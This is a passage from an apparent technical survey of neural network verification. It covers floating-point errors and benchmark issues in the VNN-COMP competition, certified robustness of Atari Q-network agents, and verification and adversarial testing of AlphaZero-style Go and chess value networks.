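### Rounding errors and wrong answers

These methods assume exact arithmetic, but both the verifier and the network run in floating point, which rounds results. In 2025 the competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They published two rankings, one that required an exact violation and one that allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, the number of wrong answers rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox and from 2 to 20 for CORA. α,β-CROWN had none in either ranking.

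A tolerance can also let one verifier prove a property and another refute it, with both answers correct under the rules. The output of the running example never falls below −1, so the property "output above −1.00005" is true. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the input x = 1 counts as a counterexample.

Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for 2026. The input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of the software on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any claim to have proved the property is wrong. If the violation holds only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers cannot use the result to penalise another tool. The fixed software still rounds its results, so borderline verdicts are repeatable but not exact.

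Proofs have no comparable check. A verifier can protect them from floating-point error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound in floating-point arithmetic on CPUs, but they don't claim this for GPUs.

Programming errors are a separate problem, and some benchmarks are designed to expose them. SAT ReLU encodes 100 random logic formulas as networks, much as the proof of NP-completeness does. The designer knows in advance which half of the formulas can be satisfied. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, and SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers. Each formula has at most 100 variables, so success on them doesn't conflict with the worst-case theorems.

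SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that attacks rarely find. SuperSimple's attack found no counterexamples in the 60 instances of the 2026 version. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, found 45 and proved 14 other properties. On the remaining instance, it gave its only wrong answer in the regular track. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on SoundnessBench and 86 on safeNLP, which reduced its score on both benchmarks to zero. Without these penalties, it would have finished third instead of fourth.

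The count of wrong answers includes invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, a new tool, gave 955 wrong answers, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported. An invalid counterexample is easy to detect, but a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a real counterexample.

The transformer benchmark shows the risk. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. However, the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all instances with counterexamples, and they warn that this may prevent the benchmark from revealing unsound verifiers. On another benchmark, ACT was penalised on seven of the eight instances that other tools had refuted. Its transformer result needs independent confirmation before it is treated as a measure of what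 verifiers can do.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

One remedy is for the verifier to output a proof along with its verdict. For branch and bound, the proof is the tree of splits and, for each final part, a list of multipliers showing that the constraints contradict each other. By Farkas' lemma, such a list exists for every linear program without a solution.

The running example has a short proof that y > −2. A counterexample would need y = h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃ ≤ −2. The proof splits on unit 3:

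- If x ≤ 0, then h₃ = 0. Adding h₁ ≥ 0 and twice h₂ ≥ 0 gives y ≥ 0.
- If x ≥ 0, then h₃ = x. Adding h₁ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ x − 1 gives h₁ + 2h₂ ≥ x − 1, so y ≥ −1.

Both results contradict y ≤ −2. The checker needs only the split and the multipliers, which are 1 and 2 for the first part and 1, 1 and 1 for the second. It confirms that the two parts cover the region and adds the inequalities in exact fractions, so rounding errors in the verifier no longer matter. Such a checker can be small enough to prove correct with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

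Developers of Marabou and NeuralSAT have published methods for producing such proofs. The main obstacle is the size of the proofs. β-CROWN examined about half a million subproblems per property on one CIFAR-10 network, and a full proof needs multipliers for every part that the verifier discarded. A proof that uses the triangle relaxation must also justify each pre-activation bound. The organisers of VNN-COMP named mandatory proofs as a long-term goal in 2025 and 2026, but neither edition required them.

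### Do the benchmarks favour verifiable networks?

These results may not carry over to ordinary networks, because some of the benchmark networks were designed or trained with verification in mind. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is affine at test time. The object detector in the YOLO benchmark has a much smaller core than the original. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained using CROWN's bounds, and lattice networks are known to allow fast verification.

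The teams also influence the choice of problems. The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track in 2026, and participants vote on which benchmarks enter that track. Most teams may also tune their tool's settings for each benchmark, which would be hard for an ordinary user. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning.

Other choices make the benchmarks harder. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the designers removed the images that plain CROWN could already prove robust, so the success rates on these benchmarks understate the share of all images that a verifier can handle. CORA includes networks with ordinary training and two kinds trained for robustness, but the published results do not separate the three.

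The organisers do not answer the objection directly, but they plan for less tuning in future competitions and for benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. They also hope that the new specification format, which allows properties involving several networks at once, will encourage harder problems.

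## Verifying Q-networks that play video games

Most networks in the previous section label images or control simple physical systems. The agents in this section play Atari 2600 games, and their networks estimate how many points each action will eventually bring. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so a small change in the input image alters its choice only if another estimate becomes the highest.

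### The deep Q-network

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, such as points. A reward that arrives k steps from now has the weight γ^k, where the discount γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The return is the weighted sum of all future rewards.

A value function gives the expected return from each state. The Q-function gives it for each state s and action a, assuming that the agent takes a now and then follows a fixed policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. For the best possible policy, the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation

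Q(s, a) = expected value of r + γ·max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. An agent that knew this function could play perfectly by always taking the action with the highest value.

A deep Q-network (DQN) approximates the function with a neural network. Training compares the two sides of the equation on recorded steps of play and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference. It computes the right-hand side using a second, more slowly updated copy of the network, called the target network, so the network learns partly from its own estimates.

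Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification*, describe the standard version for Atari games. It shrinks the screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks the last four frames, because a single frame cannot show which way a ball is moving. That makes 28,224 inputs. A filter with stride 4 moves four pixels at a time, which determines the size of each layer:

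| Layer | Filters | Output size | ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 32 of 8×8, stride 4 | 20×20×32 | 12,800 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 of 4×4, stride 2 | 9×9×64 | 5,184 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 of 3×3, stride 1 | 7×7×64 | 3,136 |
| Fully connected | – | 512 | 512 |

The network has 21,632 ReLU units in total and, with six actions, about 1.7 million parameters, 95 percent of them in the fully connected hidden layer. α,β-CROWN has handled networks with several times as many units, so size alone doesn't rule out verifying a DQN.

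### Certified actions

Let x₀ be an observation and a the action with the highest Q-value there. The action is certified for radius ε if

Q(x, a) − Q(x, b) > 0

for every other action b and every x in the box of radius ε around x₀. This is the robustness property from the first section, with actions in place of labels. In his tutorial, Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, solves one minimisation for each competing output. A game with six actions needs five of them, and the full Atari set of 18 actions needs 17.

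The verifier has to bound each difference between Q-values as a single quantity. Suppose Q_a = z + 1 and Q_b = z, where z is a hidden value between 0 and 5. If the verifier bounds them separately, it finds that Q_a lies between 1 and 6 and Q_b between 0 and 5. These intervals overlap, so they don't establish which action has the higher value. But Q_a − Q_b is always 1. To use this, the verifier subtracts the two rows of weights in the last layer before it starts the backward pass. The coefficient of z becomes 1 − 1 = 0, so uncertainty about z no longer affects the bound.

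This is especially useful for Q-networks. All the actions in one state lead to mostly the same future, because the agent can often correct a poor step with the next one. Their Q-values may all be near 10 and differ by only 0.1, so separate bounds would have to be accurate to about one percent to certify anything.

Small gaps can also make certification fail for harmless reasons. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) reports that four of the six actions in Pong have no effect. When the best move is to leave the paddle alone, these four have the same true value, and the network's ranking among them is arbitrary. A tiny change in the picture may swap two of them, so a verifier would correctly not certify the action, even though the swap doesn't affect the game.

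### Choosing the action with the highest lower bound

An agent has to act even when no action can be certified, so Everett and colleagues use the bounds to choose the action. Their method is CARRL, which Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) first presented in a shorter version. It assumes that noise or an attacker has changed the observation by at most ε, so the true observation lies in a box around the one received. CARRL computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over that box and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

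In one of their tests, a vehicle earns 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision. Suppose the Q-values are as follows:

| Action | Q at the received observation | Bounds over the box |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.9 | −0.2 to 0.95 |
| Turn | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.75 |

An ordinary DQN goes straight. CARRL turns, because going straight might be much worse if the other vehicle is slightly closer than it appears.

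CARRL also reports an upper bound on how far the chosen action's Q-value could fall below the best action's, whatever the true observation is. It subtracts the chosen action's lower bound from the highest upper bound of any action, here 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35. Because CARRL bounds each Q-value separately, it can greatly overstate this shortfall. For Q_a = z + 1 and Q_b = z, it correctly chooses a but reports a possible shortfall of 6 − 1 = 5. Bounding the difference between the Q-values jointly would show that the shortfall is 0.

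CARRL computes its lower bounds with an incomplete method, Fast-Lin, which is the form of linear bound propagation in which both lines have the same slope. Loose bounds can make CARRL choose a different action than it would with exact minima, but the loss in value it reports is still a valid upper limit. Everett and colleagues also tried tighter bounds from a linear program. For radii below 0.1, the two versions chose the same action more than 99 percent of the time.

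These networks were tiny compared with those used for Atari games. The collision-avoidance network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the network for balancing a pole on a cart had two layers of four. In the cart task, an attack of size 0.075 reduced the ordinary agent's average reward from 200, the maximum, to 105. CARRL with a radius of 0.1 restored the average to 200. Too large a radius makes the agent overcautious. In the collision task, the agent eventually fled from the other vehicle and never reached its goal.

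The Pong experiment used the full-size convolutional network but no linear bounds. The attacker could move the ball down by up to seven pixels. CARRL listed every position from which the ball might have been moved, ran the network on each resulting picture, and took the lowest Q-value for each action. This minimum is exact because CARRL checked every possible picture, of which there were at most eight. A moved ball changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a box with a small radius around the original picture would not include this attack. But the method works only when there are few possible pictures. It could not check a box in which each of 28,224 inputs can take three grey levels, because that box contains 3^28,224 pictures.

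### Training agents whose actions can be certified

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, changed the training instead. Their agent, SA-DQN, adds a penalty to the usual loss. For each training observation, with best action a, the penalty is

max(M, −c), where M = the largest value of Q(x, b) − Q(x, a) over the box and over all b ≠ a,

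and c is a small positive constant. If M is negative, no picture in the box changes the action. Once a wins everywhere by at least c, training gains nothing from a wider gap.

Finding M exactly is a verification problem, too slow to solve at every training step. One version of SA-DQN replaces M with an upper bound from a convex relaxation, and another searches for the worst picture with projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack. After training, Zhang and colleagues used the relaxation to certify actions during play. This check is incomplete, so an uncertified action may still be robust. Their "action certification rate" is the share of actions taken that were certified.

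RADIAL-RL, from Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, uses interval arithmetic, which is cheaper and looser. For each alternative b to the action a taken, the loss contains the product

D·max(0, upper bound of Q_b − lower bound of Q_a + D/2).

Here D is the amount by which Q_a exceeds Q_b at the unchanged observation, or zero if it doesn't. The second factor measures how far the two intervals overlap, plus a safety margin. Multiplying by D gives an overlap little weight when the two actions are almost equally good, as with the idle moves in Pong.

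For Q_a = z + 1 and Q_b = z, D is 1 and the loss is 1·(5 − 1 + 1/2) = 4.5, although z never affects which action is chosen. A common design, the dueling network, computes Q(s, a) as V(s) + A(s, a), where V is the value of the state and A is the advantage of the action. V cancels when two actions are compared, so Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the problem by bounding only the advantages. If V = z and the advantages are 1 and 0, the overlap is max(0, 0 − 1 + 1/2) = 0, so the loss is 0.

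The tests of the agents covered four games with ε = 1/255, which lets every pixel change by up to one grey level out of 255. Each pair of scores gives the average reward without an attack and under a PGD attack on every frame.

| Game | Ordinary DQN | SA-DQN | SA-DQN, certified | RADIAL-DQN | RADIAL-DQN, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 → −21 | 21 → 21 | 100% | 21 → 21 | 89.4% |
| Freeway | 33.9 → 0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 100% | 33.2 → 33.4 | 99.8% |
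| BankHeist | 1,326 → 30 | 1,238 → 1,237 | 97.6% | 1,350 → 1,350 | 98.1% |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 → 0 | 45,870 → 44,300 | 60.2% | 44,495 → 44,445 | 99.4% |

A perturbation of one grey level turned the ordinary DQN's perfect score in Pong into the worst possible one. None of the ordinary DQN's actions could be certified in any game. Both kinds of robust training prevented the collapse and lowered scores in ordinary play little or not at all, except in Freeway, where SA-DQN lost about four points. RADIAL-DQN also trained faster, taking 17 hours compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

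The certification rates vary more than the table shows. In their own test, Zhang and colleagues reported 47.5 percent for SA-DQN in RoadRunner, not the table's 60.2 percent. The rate also depends heavily on whether training used the relaxation. The version of SA-DQN trained against attacks scored 21 in Pong with and without an attack, but its certification rate was zero. An agent can withstand every attack in the test even when the bounds on its network are too loose to prove anything.

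The certificates for RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN cover only perturbations of a single grey level (ε = 1/255), so the only evidence of robustness at larger radii comes from attacks. Under attacks with ε = 5/255, RADIAL-DQN still scored 21 in Pong and 23,820 in RoadRunner, while SA-DQN fell to about −20 and 3,350.

### Running a complete verifier on an Atari network

A complete verifier could in principle decide the actions that the relaxations leave open. Lazarus and Kochenderfer tried this on Q\*bert, with 50 observations and 30 minutes for each. They allowed changes whose absolute sizes add up to at most 0.01 over the whole picture, where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. By this measure the region is very small. In the box with ε = 1/255, the changes can add up to 28,224/255, or about 111. (Neither region contains the other, since a single pixel can change by 2.5 grey levels in the first and by only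 one in the second.)

Marabou, the SMT-based verifier from the section on splitting rules, proved none of the 50 properties for an ordinary DQN. Lazarus and Kochenderfer then trained binarised networks, in which most weights are +1 or −1 and each hidden unit outputs only the sign of its pre-activation.

Binarising a DQN without other changes ruined its play. Keeping the target network in full precision during training recovered part of the lost performance, and adding two convolutional layers recovered most of the rest. The verifier encodes the binarised networks as mixed-integer programs, so it is also complete.

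| Network | Average score in Q\*bert | Actions proved, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 2,017 | 0 |
| Binarised, same architecture | 498 | 39 |
| Binarised, two more layers | 2,033 | 26 |

A random player scores 148. The binarised network that was easiest to verify played badly, and the one that matched the DQN could be verified for about half of the observations. The published counts do not show how many of the unproved properties had counterexamples and how many timed out.

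The small region helps to explain why binarised networks are easier to verify. Leaving aside scaling factors, a first-layer unit adds and subtracts pixel values. If the pixel changes add up to at most 0.01, the unit's pre-activation moves by at most 0.01, so its sign can change only if it was already within 0.01 of the threshold. All other first-layer outputs are fixed. If no first-layer sign changes, the later layers and the Q-values stay exactly the same. In a ReLU network, by contrast, every active unit passes small changes on to the next layer.

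At larger radii this advantage disappears, because many sign functions can change output at once. That may also explain the lack of proofs for the competition's traffic-sign classifiers, which contain sign functions too.

The zero for the ordinary DQN is due more to the tool than to the network. Several verifiers of Marabou's generation had already failed on smaller image networks, and Lazarus and Kochenderfer did not try one that runs on a GPU. Their DQN was also trained in the ordinary way, whereas most actions of the robustly trained SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN can be certified without branching. Since α,β-CROWN proved many images robust on CNN-B-Adv, a slightly smaller network, it could probably certify some actions of a robustly trained DQN that the relaxations alone cannot certify.

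### From one observation to an episode

Certifying an action gives a guarantee about one observation, but a player cares about the score at the end of an episode, which is one complete game.

If every action in an episode is certified, the guarantee extends to the score. The attacker cannot change the action at the first step, so the game moves to the same next state as it would have without the attack. The same is true at every later step. Zhang and colleagues could guarantee the score in Pong this way because SA-DQN's certification rate there was 100 percent. The guarantee covers only the episodes they played, since a game that starts differently contains observations that were not checked.

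If even one action in an episode is uncertified, it may change, and the game may then enter states that never occurred in the original episode. The certificates from the original episode do not apply to those states. SA-DQN's certification rate in BankHeist is 97.6 percent, so an episode of 1,000 decisions contains about 24 uncertified actions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a certified score is impossible for most tasks, because the way a game responds to actions is too complex.

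They do prove a general bound on the loss. For any policy, an attacker can lower the expected return by at most

2·(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²)·R·T,

where R is the largest possible reward in one step and T measures how much the attacker can change the policy's choice in the worst state. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, T is 0 if the attacker cannot change the action in any state, and 1 otherwise. With γ = 0.99 and T = 1, the bound is 19,802·R. But the return itself always lies between −100·R and 100·R, so no attack could cost more than 200·R. For a DQN, the theorem therefore gives either a loss of zero or no information. Its practical use is to motivate the training penalty.

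Oikarinen and colleagues directly bound the score of a whole episode under attack. At each step, they use the bounds on the Q-values to find every action that an attacker might be able to cause, meaning every action whose upper bound is at least the highest lower bound. Following all of these actions through the game gives a tree of possible episodes, and the lowest score in the tree is the absolute worst-case reward. If both the agent and the game are deterministic, no attack within the radius can push the score below this value.

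The tree grows exponentially with the number of uncertified steps. RADIAL-DQN certifies 89.4 percent of steps in Pong, so at that rate a 1,000-step episode would have 106 uncertified steps. With two possible actions at each, there would be 2^106 episodes to play.

The greedy worst-case reward follows only one path, taking the action with the lowest Q-value whenever several are possible. This needs just one episode, but the result is an estimate, because an attacker might allow a good move now to set up a worse outcome later, and the network's Q-values may rank the actions wrongly. In a small test on Freeway, where the agent had to score its first point within 80 frames, the greedy measure agreed with the full tree in every episode at three of the five radii. At the other two, it agreed in 37 of 40 episodes and was too high in three.

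The certification rate is a poor predictor of the greedy worst-case reward. In Pong, RADIAL-DQN certified fewer actions than SA-DQN, yet both had a greedy worst-case reward of 21. Some of RADIAL-DQN's uncertified steps may be ties between idle moves. The score under the PGD attack can also be misleading. In RoadRunner, SA-DQN scored 44,300 under this attack, but its greedy worst-case reward was 0. The attack is designed only to change the action, regardless of how harmful the new one is.

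### Certifying the return with random noise

Other methods certify the return of a whole episode without bounding the network. CROP (Certifying Robust Policies) uses randomized smoothing to certify both single actions and cumulative reward. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents for this kind of certificate. It combines policy smoothing with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about how well any test can tell two distributions apart, to get a tight bound on the expected return.

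In policy smoothing, the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before it chooses an action. Let p be the probability that this noisy agent reaches a certain score when nobody attacks it. Now let an attacker change the observations, with the squares of all changes in the whole episode adding up to at most B². To the agent, the attack is a small shift in noise that was already there. Reaching the score is an event that depends on the noisy observations, so it can serve as a test for whether the shift is present. The lemma limits how well any such test can work, and the probability of reaching the score under attack is therefore at least

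Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.99, the guaranteed probability is 0.91 for B = σ and 0.63 for B = 2σ. Repeating the calculation for several scores gives a lower bound on the expected return.

This answers the objection that certificates cover only single observations. The game can be as complex as it likes, because the argument treats it as part of the test, and the size of the network doesn't matter either. The guarantee has conditions of its own, however:

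- It applies to the agent that acts on noisy observations, which may play worse than the original.
- Nobody can compute p exactly. Playing many noisy episodes gives a lower limit on p that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99 percent.
- The attacker has one budget for the entire episode.

The last condition makes these certificates hard to compare with those for SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN. Changing all 28,224 inputs of a single observation by 1/255 uses a budget of √28,224/255, or about 0.66. Doing so at 1,000 steps uses 0.66·√1,000, or about 21. Even with noise of σ = 0.1, which shifts a typical pixel by 25 grey levels, B/σ would be about 210, which leaves no guarantee. Smoothing is suited to defending against an attacker who can interfere only briefly or very weakly. Against an attacker who can change every frame by one grey level, certifying each action with bounds is the stronger method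 when it succeeds.

### Estimated and true returns

Verifying a Q-network bounds its value estimates, which may differ from the true values. If the estimates are always within e of the true values under the best policy, an action that CARRL certifies as at most c worse than the best could really be as much as c + 2e worse, because the network might underestimate the best action by e and overestimate the chosen one by e. Even a fully certified action, with c = 0, could be 2e worse. A verifier cannot compute e from the weights alone, because e also depends on how the game responds. Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the optimal Q-function, which would make e zero, but they acknowledge that this assumption fails when a very cautious agent reaches situations unlike those in training.

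A network can also easily achieve robustness by playing badly. A network that ignores the screen always takes the same action, and a verifier can certify that action for every radius. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, where one action in each state earns a reward of 1. The best policy has a return of 100. An attacker who can make any state look like any other reduces this to 0 by making the agent choose wrongly every time. An agent that chooses at random has a return of 50 with or without an attack.

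*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe et al., 2021) checks how agents behave in the game without an attacker. It defines 43 safety properties for about 30 Atari games, such as not losing a life. Because the games are deterministic, the method can play each one to the end in the emulator from every start the test setup allows and inspect every state that occurs. This proves or refutes a property for those starts without computing any bounds on the network.

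Five well-known types of agent, including DQN, all violated 24 of the properties when tested, and only four properties held for all of them. Some violations were easy to avoid. In Assault, the player loses a life if the gun overheats, and holding fire one frame earlier always prevents this, yet every agent let the gun overheat. An agent could overheat the gun even if its action were certified at every step, because the certificate would only prove that small changes to the picture don't stop it from firing.

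Their remedy adds a shield and leaves the network unchanged. Before each move, the shield plays out the possible continuations for a few steps in the emulator, blocks the actions that can lead to a violation, and lets the agent choose among the rest. Looking three steps ahead was enough to fix every violated property they considered simple. The shield needs an exact simulator of the game during play.

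## Verifying the value networks of board-game programs

A program that plays chess or Go can simulate the game exactly, because the rules determine the position after each move. AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, built by DeepMind, use the rules to look ahead and a neural network to evaluate the positions they reach. The network takes a position and returns a value, which estimates the outcome for the player to move, and a policy, which gives each move a probability.

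### The size of an AlphaZero-type network

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo Zero's input is 17 planes of 19×19 zeros and ones. Eight planes mark the current player's stones in the eight most recent positions, eight mark the opponent's, and the last gives the colour to play. That makes 6,137 inputs. They pass through one convolutional layer and then a tower of 19 or 39 residual blocks. Each block has two convolutions with 256 filters of 3×3, and adds its input to the result before the last ReLU. A tower with 19 blocks therefore has 1 + 2·19 = 39 layers of ReLU units.

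The chess network has the same form on a smaller board. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) gives the output of each block as 8×8×256 numbers, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) confirms that there are 19 blocks, each with two convolutions. The value head follows these blocks, and the Chessprogramming wiki describes it as a single 1×1 filter, a layer of 256 ReLU units and one output with a tanh.

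| Network | Units per layer | ReLU layers in the tower | ReLU units in the tower | ReLU units in the value head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 19 blocks | 92,416 | 39 | 3,604,224 | 617 |
| Go, 39 blocks | 92,416 | 79 | 7,300,864 | 617 |
| Chess, 19 blocks | 16,384 | 39 | 638,976 | 320 |

AlphaZero's chess network also limits the output of each block to 15. The network is still piecewise linear, because each limited unit equals relu(z) − relu(z − 15), but the limit adds as many as 327,680 ReLU units to the count.

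The tanh in the value head is curved, but a verifier can remove it when the property is a threshold on the value v = tanh(s). Tanh always increases, so proving v > 0.5 amounts to proving s > 0.549. This also works for a property that limits how far the value may move from its level at one fixed position. It doesn't work for the difference between the values of two positions that both vary, because the same difference in s gives a smaller difference in v near the ends of the range. The AlphaZero baseline in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) still uses this design, with a ReLU tower and a tanh output.

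The smaller Go network has 167 times as many ReLU units as the Atari DQN, but only about 22.5 million weights, a sixth as many as VGGNet16. Computing a single bound on its output is feasible. Suppose a verifier runs linear bound propagation from every unit in the tower back to the input. Passing one unit's coefficients back through one convolution takes about 213 million multiplications, so computing all the lower and upper bounds takes about 3 × 10^16, or less than an hour at 10^13 multiplications per second.

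It is much less certain how tight the bound would be after 39 layers. Relaxations certified no action of the ordinary Atari DQN, which has only four hidden layers. The effect of a small change to a Go board also spreads quickly through the network. One extra stone affects at most 9·256 = 2,304 pre-activations in the first layer, since each filter covers 3×3 points. The affected square then grows to 5×5 in the second layer, 7×7 in the third, and so on. It covers the whole board by layer 9 if the stone is at the centre and by layer 18 if it is in a corner, so every unit in the remaining 21 layers may depend on the new stone.

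An arXiv search in October 2026 for verified AlphaZero value networks returned no complete verification of a network of this size.

### Networks that are not piecewise linear

Some successors of AlphaZero don't fit the standard setting. One is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. The largest of the typical sizes listed in its *Neural network topology* has 24 blocks of 320 filters, or about a million units. The blocks also contain squeeze-and-excitation layers, which average each filter's output over the board, compute a factor for each filter from the averages, and multiply the filter's output by that factor. The output and the factor both depend on the position, so the verifier has to relax their product as well as the ReLUs. A program that replaced the tower with a transformer would have similar products in every attention layer.

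Integer arithmetic makes a network faster but creates a different problem. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) studies networks in which each layer adds up integers, multiplies the sum by a scaling factor and rounds down. With a factor of 1/64, a sum of 63 becomes 0 and 64 becomes 1. The output therefore rises in steps, which sloping lines fit poorly. Interval arithmetic still works. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the verifier can round the bounds just as the network rounds its values.

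Lechner and colleagues also cite earlier work in which networks verified to be robust became vulnerable after conversion to integers. A proof about a floating-point value network therefore wouldn't cover an integer version of it, even if the two versions choose the same move in almost every game.

### Choosing a property

A box of small radius around an Atari picture contains many other pictures. In Go, every input is 0 or 1, so two different positions differ by 1 in at least one input. A box with a radius below 1 therefore contains only the position at its centre, and running the network once is enough to check the usual robustness property. A box of radius 1 contains every position in the game, so the property then covers all of them.

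The other points in such a box do not represent board positions. Some have half a stone on an intersection, or stones of both colours on the same one. Others have planes that are inconsistent with each other. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that the planes for successive boards are nearly identical, because each player adds only one stone at a time.

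The network may violate a property at one of these points, but the violation is irrelevant to the game. In the running example, y = relu(−x) + 2·relu(x − 1) − relu(x), suppose that only the even numbers from −4 to 4 are real inputs. The outputs there are 4, 2, 0, 0 and 2, so the property y > −1/2 holds for every real input. A verifier that works on the whole interval finds a counterexample at x = 1, where y = −1. If it excludes the gap between 0 and 2 and computes lower bounds on y separately for x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 2, both bounds are 0, which proves the property.

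A useful property for Go has to specify a set of positions and how the network's output should behave on them. For images, people assume that a tiny change to the pixels leaves the label unchanged. In Go, a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies, so adding a stone should often change the network's output.

### Adding meaningless stones

Lan and colleagues looked for added stones that should make no difference. Their examiner was KataGo, a strong open-source program, with a 40-block network and 800 simulations per position. A simulation is one step of the program's search and usually evaluates one new position. A stone counted as meaningless if the examiner's estimate of the winning probability after adding it was within 0.1 of the estimate after a pass. The stone also had to lie inside territory that one player already controlled, which makes it easier for people to check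 that the stone is meaningless.

The attack first adds one stone and a pass, so that the same player is to move. If this fails throughout a game, the attack adds one stone of each colour. It succeeds against the value if the network's estimate was within 0.15 of the examiner's before the change and is wrong by at least 0.5 afterwards. It succeeds against the policy if the network switches from a good move to one that lowers the winning probability by at least 0.5. Lan and colleagues also required the old move to remain good in the new position and the new move to have been bad in the old one.

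They tested the networks of four programs, without any search, on 99 games. The table gives the share of games in which one or two added stones misled the network, for thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7:

| Network | Value, 0.5 | Value, 0.7 | Policy, 0.5 | Policy, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 94% | 92% | 82% |
| Leela Zero | 98% | 84% | 97% | 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 87% | 97% | 88% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 96% | 89% |

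These are shares of games, and a game counted if at least one of its changed positions, about 600,000 on average, caused a failure. The attack ran the network on about 128,000 positions per game for KataGo's policy at the lower threshold, but on only 40 for CGI's value. Failures of KataGo's policy are therefore rare among the changed positions, although nearly every game contains one.

Three amateur players reviewed 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed in 90 percent of cases that the added stones were meaningless. When the network had chosen its move without search, they could always see that the move was a mistake.

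The added stones also change the history planes, because they become the latest two moves and push the earlier boards back two places. Lan and colleagues found that the policies relied too much on the last move. When they averaged KataGo's policy with its policy for the same board reached through a different order of recent moves, the success rate of the policy attack on 19 games fell from 84 to 58 percent with one added stone, and from 100 to 89 percent with up to two.

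### Counting the positions

To check the effect of adding one stone of each colour to a Go position, we can run the network on every resulting position, without a relaxation. The board has 361 points, so there are at most 361·360 = 129,960 ways to place the two stones, and fewer if the board already has stones on it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero evaluates 16,000 Go positions per second. At that speed, checking them all takes about eight seconds. Apart from rounding, such enumeration is sound and complete, and it works equally well for integer networks and transformers.

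Larger sets soon rule it out. The following counts are for an empty board and ignore the order of the moves:

| Added stones of each colour | Positions | Time at 16,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 129,960 | 8 seconds |
| 2 | 4.2 billion | 3 days |
| 3 | 5.9 × 10^13 | 117 years |

With three stones of each colour, a verifier would have to bound many positions at once. Linear bound propagation needs only a small change for this. Let d_p be 1 if there is an extra black stone on point p and 0 otherwise, and suppose the backward pass gives

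s ≥ c + the sum of w_p·d_p over the empty points.

The lower bound over the full box is c plus every negative weight, but if there are at most k extra stones, only the k most negative weights are added. With c = 1 and 200 empty points that each have weight −0.02, the lower bound is −3 over the full box and 0.94 with a limit of three stones. The same rule tightens every intermediate bound.

The relaxed set still contains positions with fractional stones, so the verifier would split on whether a point is occupied. After enough splits, each part contains one position, and the verifier can compute the network's output exactly. Captures complicate the encoding because a new stone can remove others from the board, and the verifier would have to treat those cases separately.

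Even a complete enumeration shows only how the network's output changes. Deciding whether a change in output is a mistake takes far more work, because it requires knowing the position's correct value. At AlphaZero's speed, running the network on the 600,000 changed positions of an average game takes 38 seconds, but searching each one with 800 simulations takes more than eight hours.

Lan and colleagues avoid most of this work with a simple inequality. In a successful value attack, the network's value for the new position differs from the examiner's by at least 0.5, and the examiner's values for the new and old positions differ by at most 0.1. The network's value for the new position must therefore differ by at least 0.4 from the examiner's value for the old one, which is already known. This test eliminates more than 99 percent of the candidates without another search.

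The examiner is a program of the same kind as the one it tests, so it may make the same mistake. Lan and colleagues partly guard against this by forcing it to consider the best move from the original position, but its result is still only strong evidence, not a proof.

### Games small enough to solve

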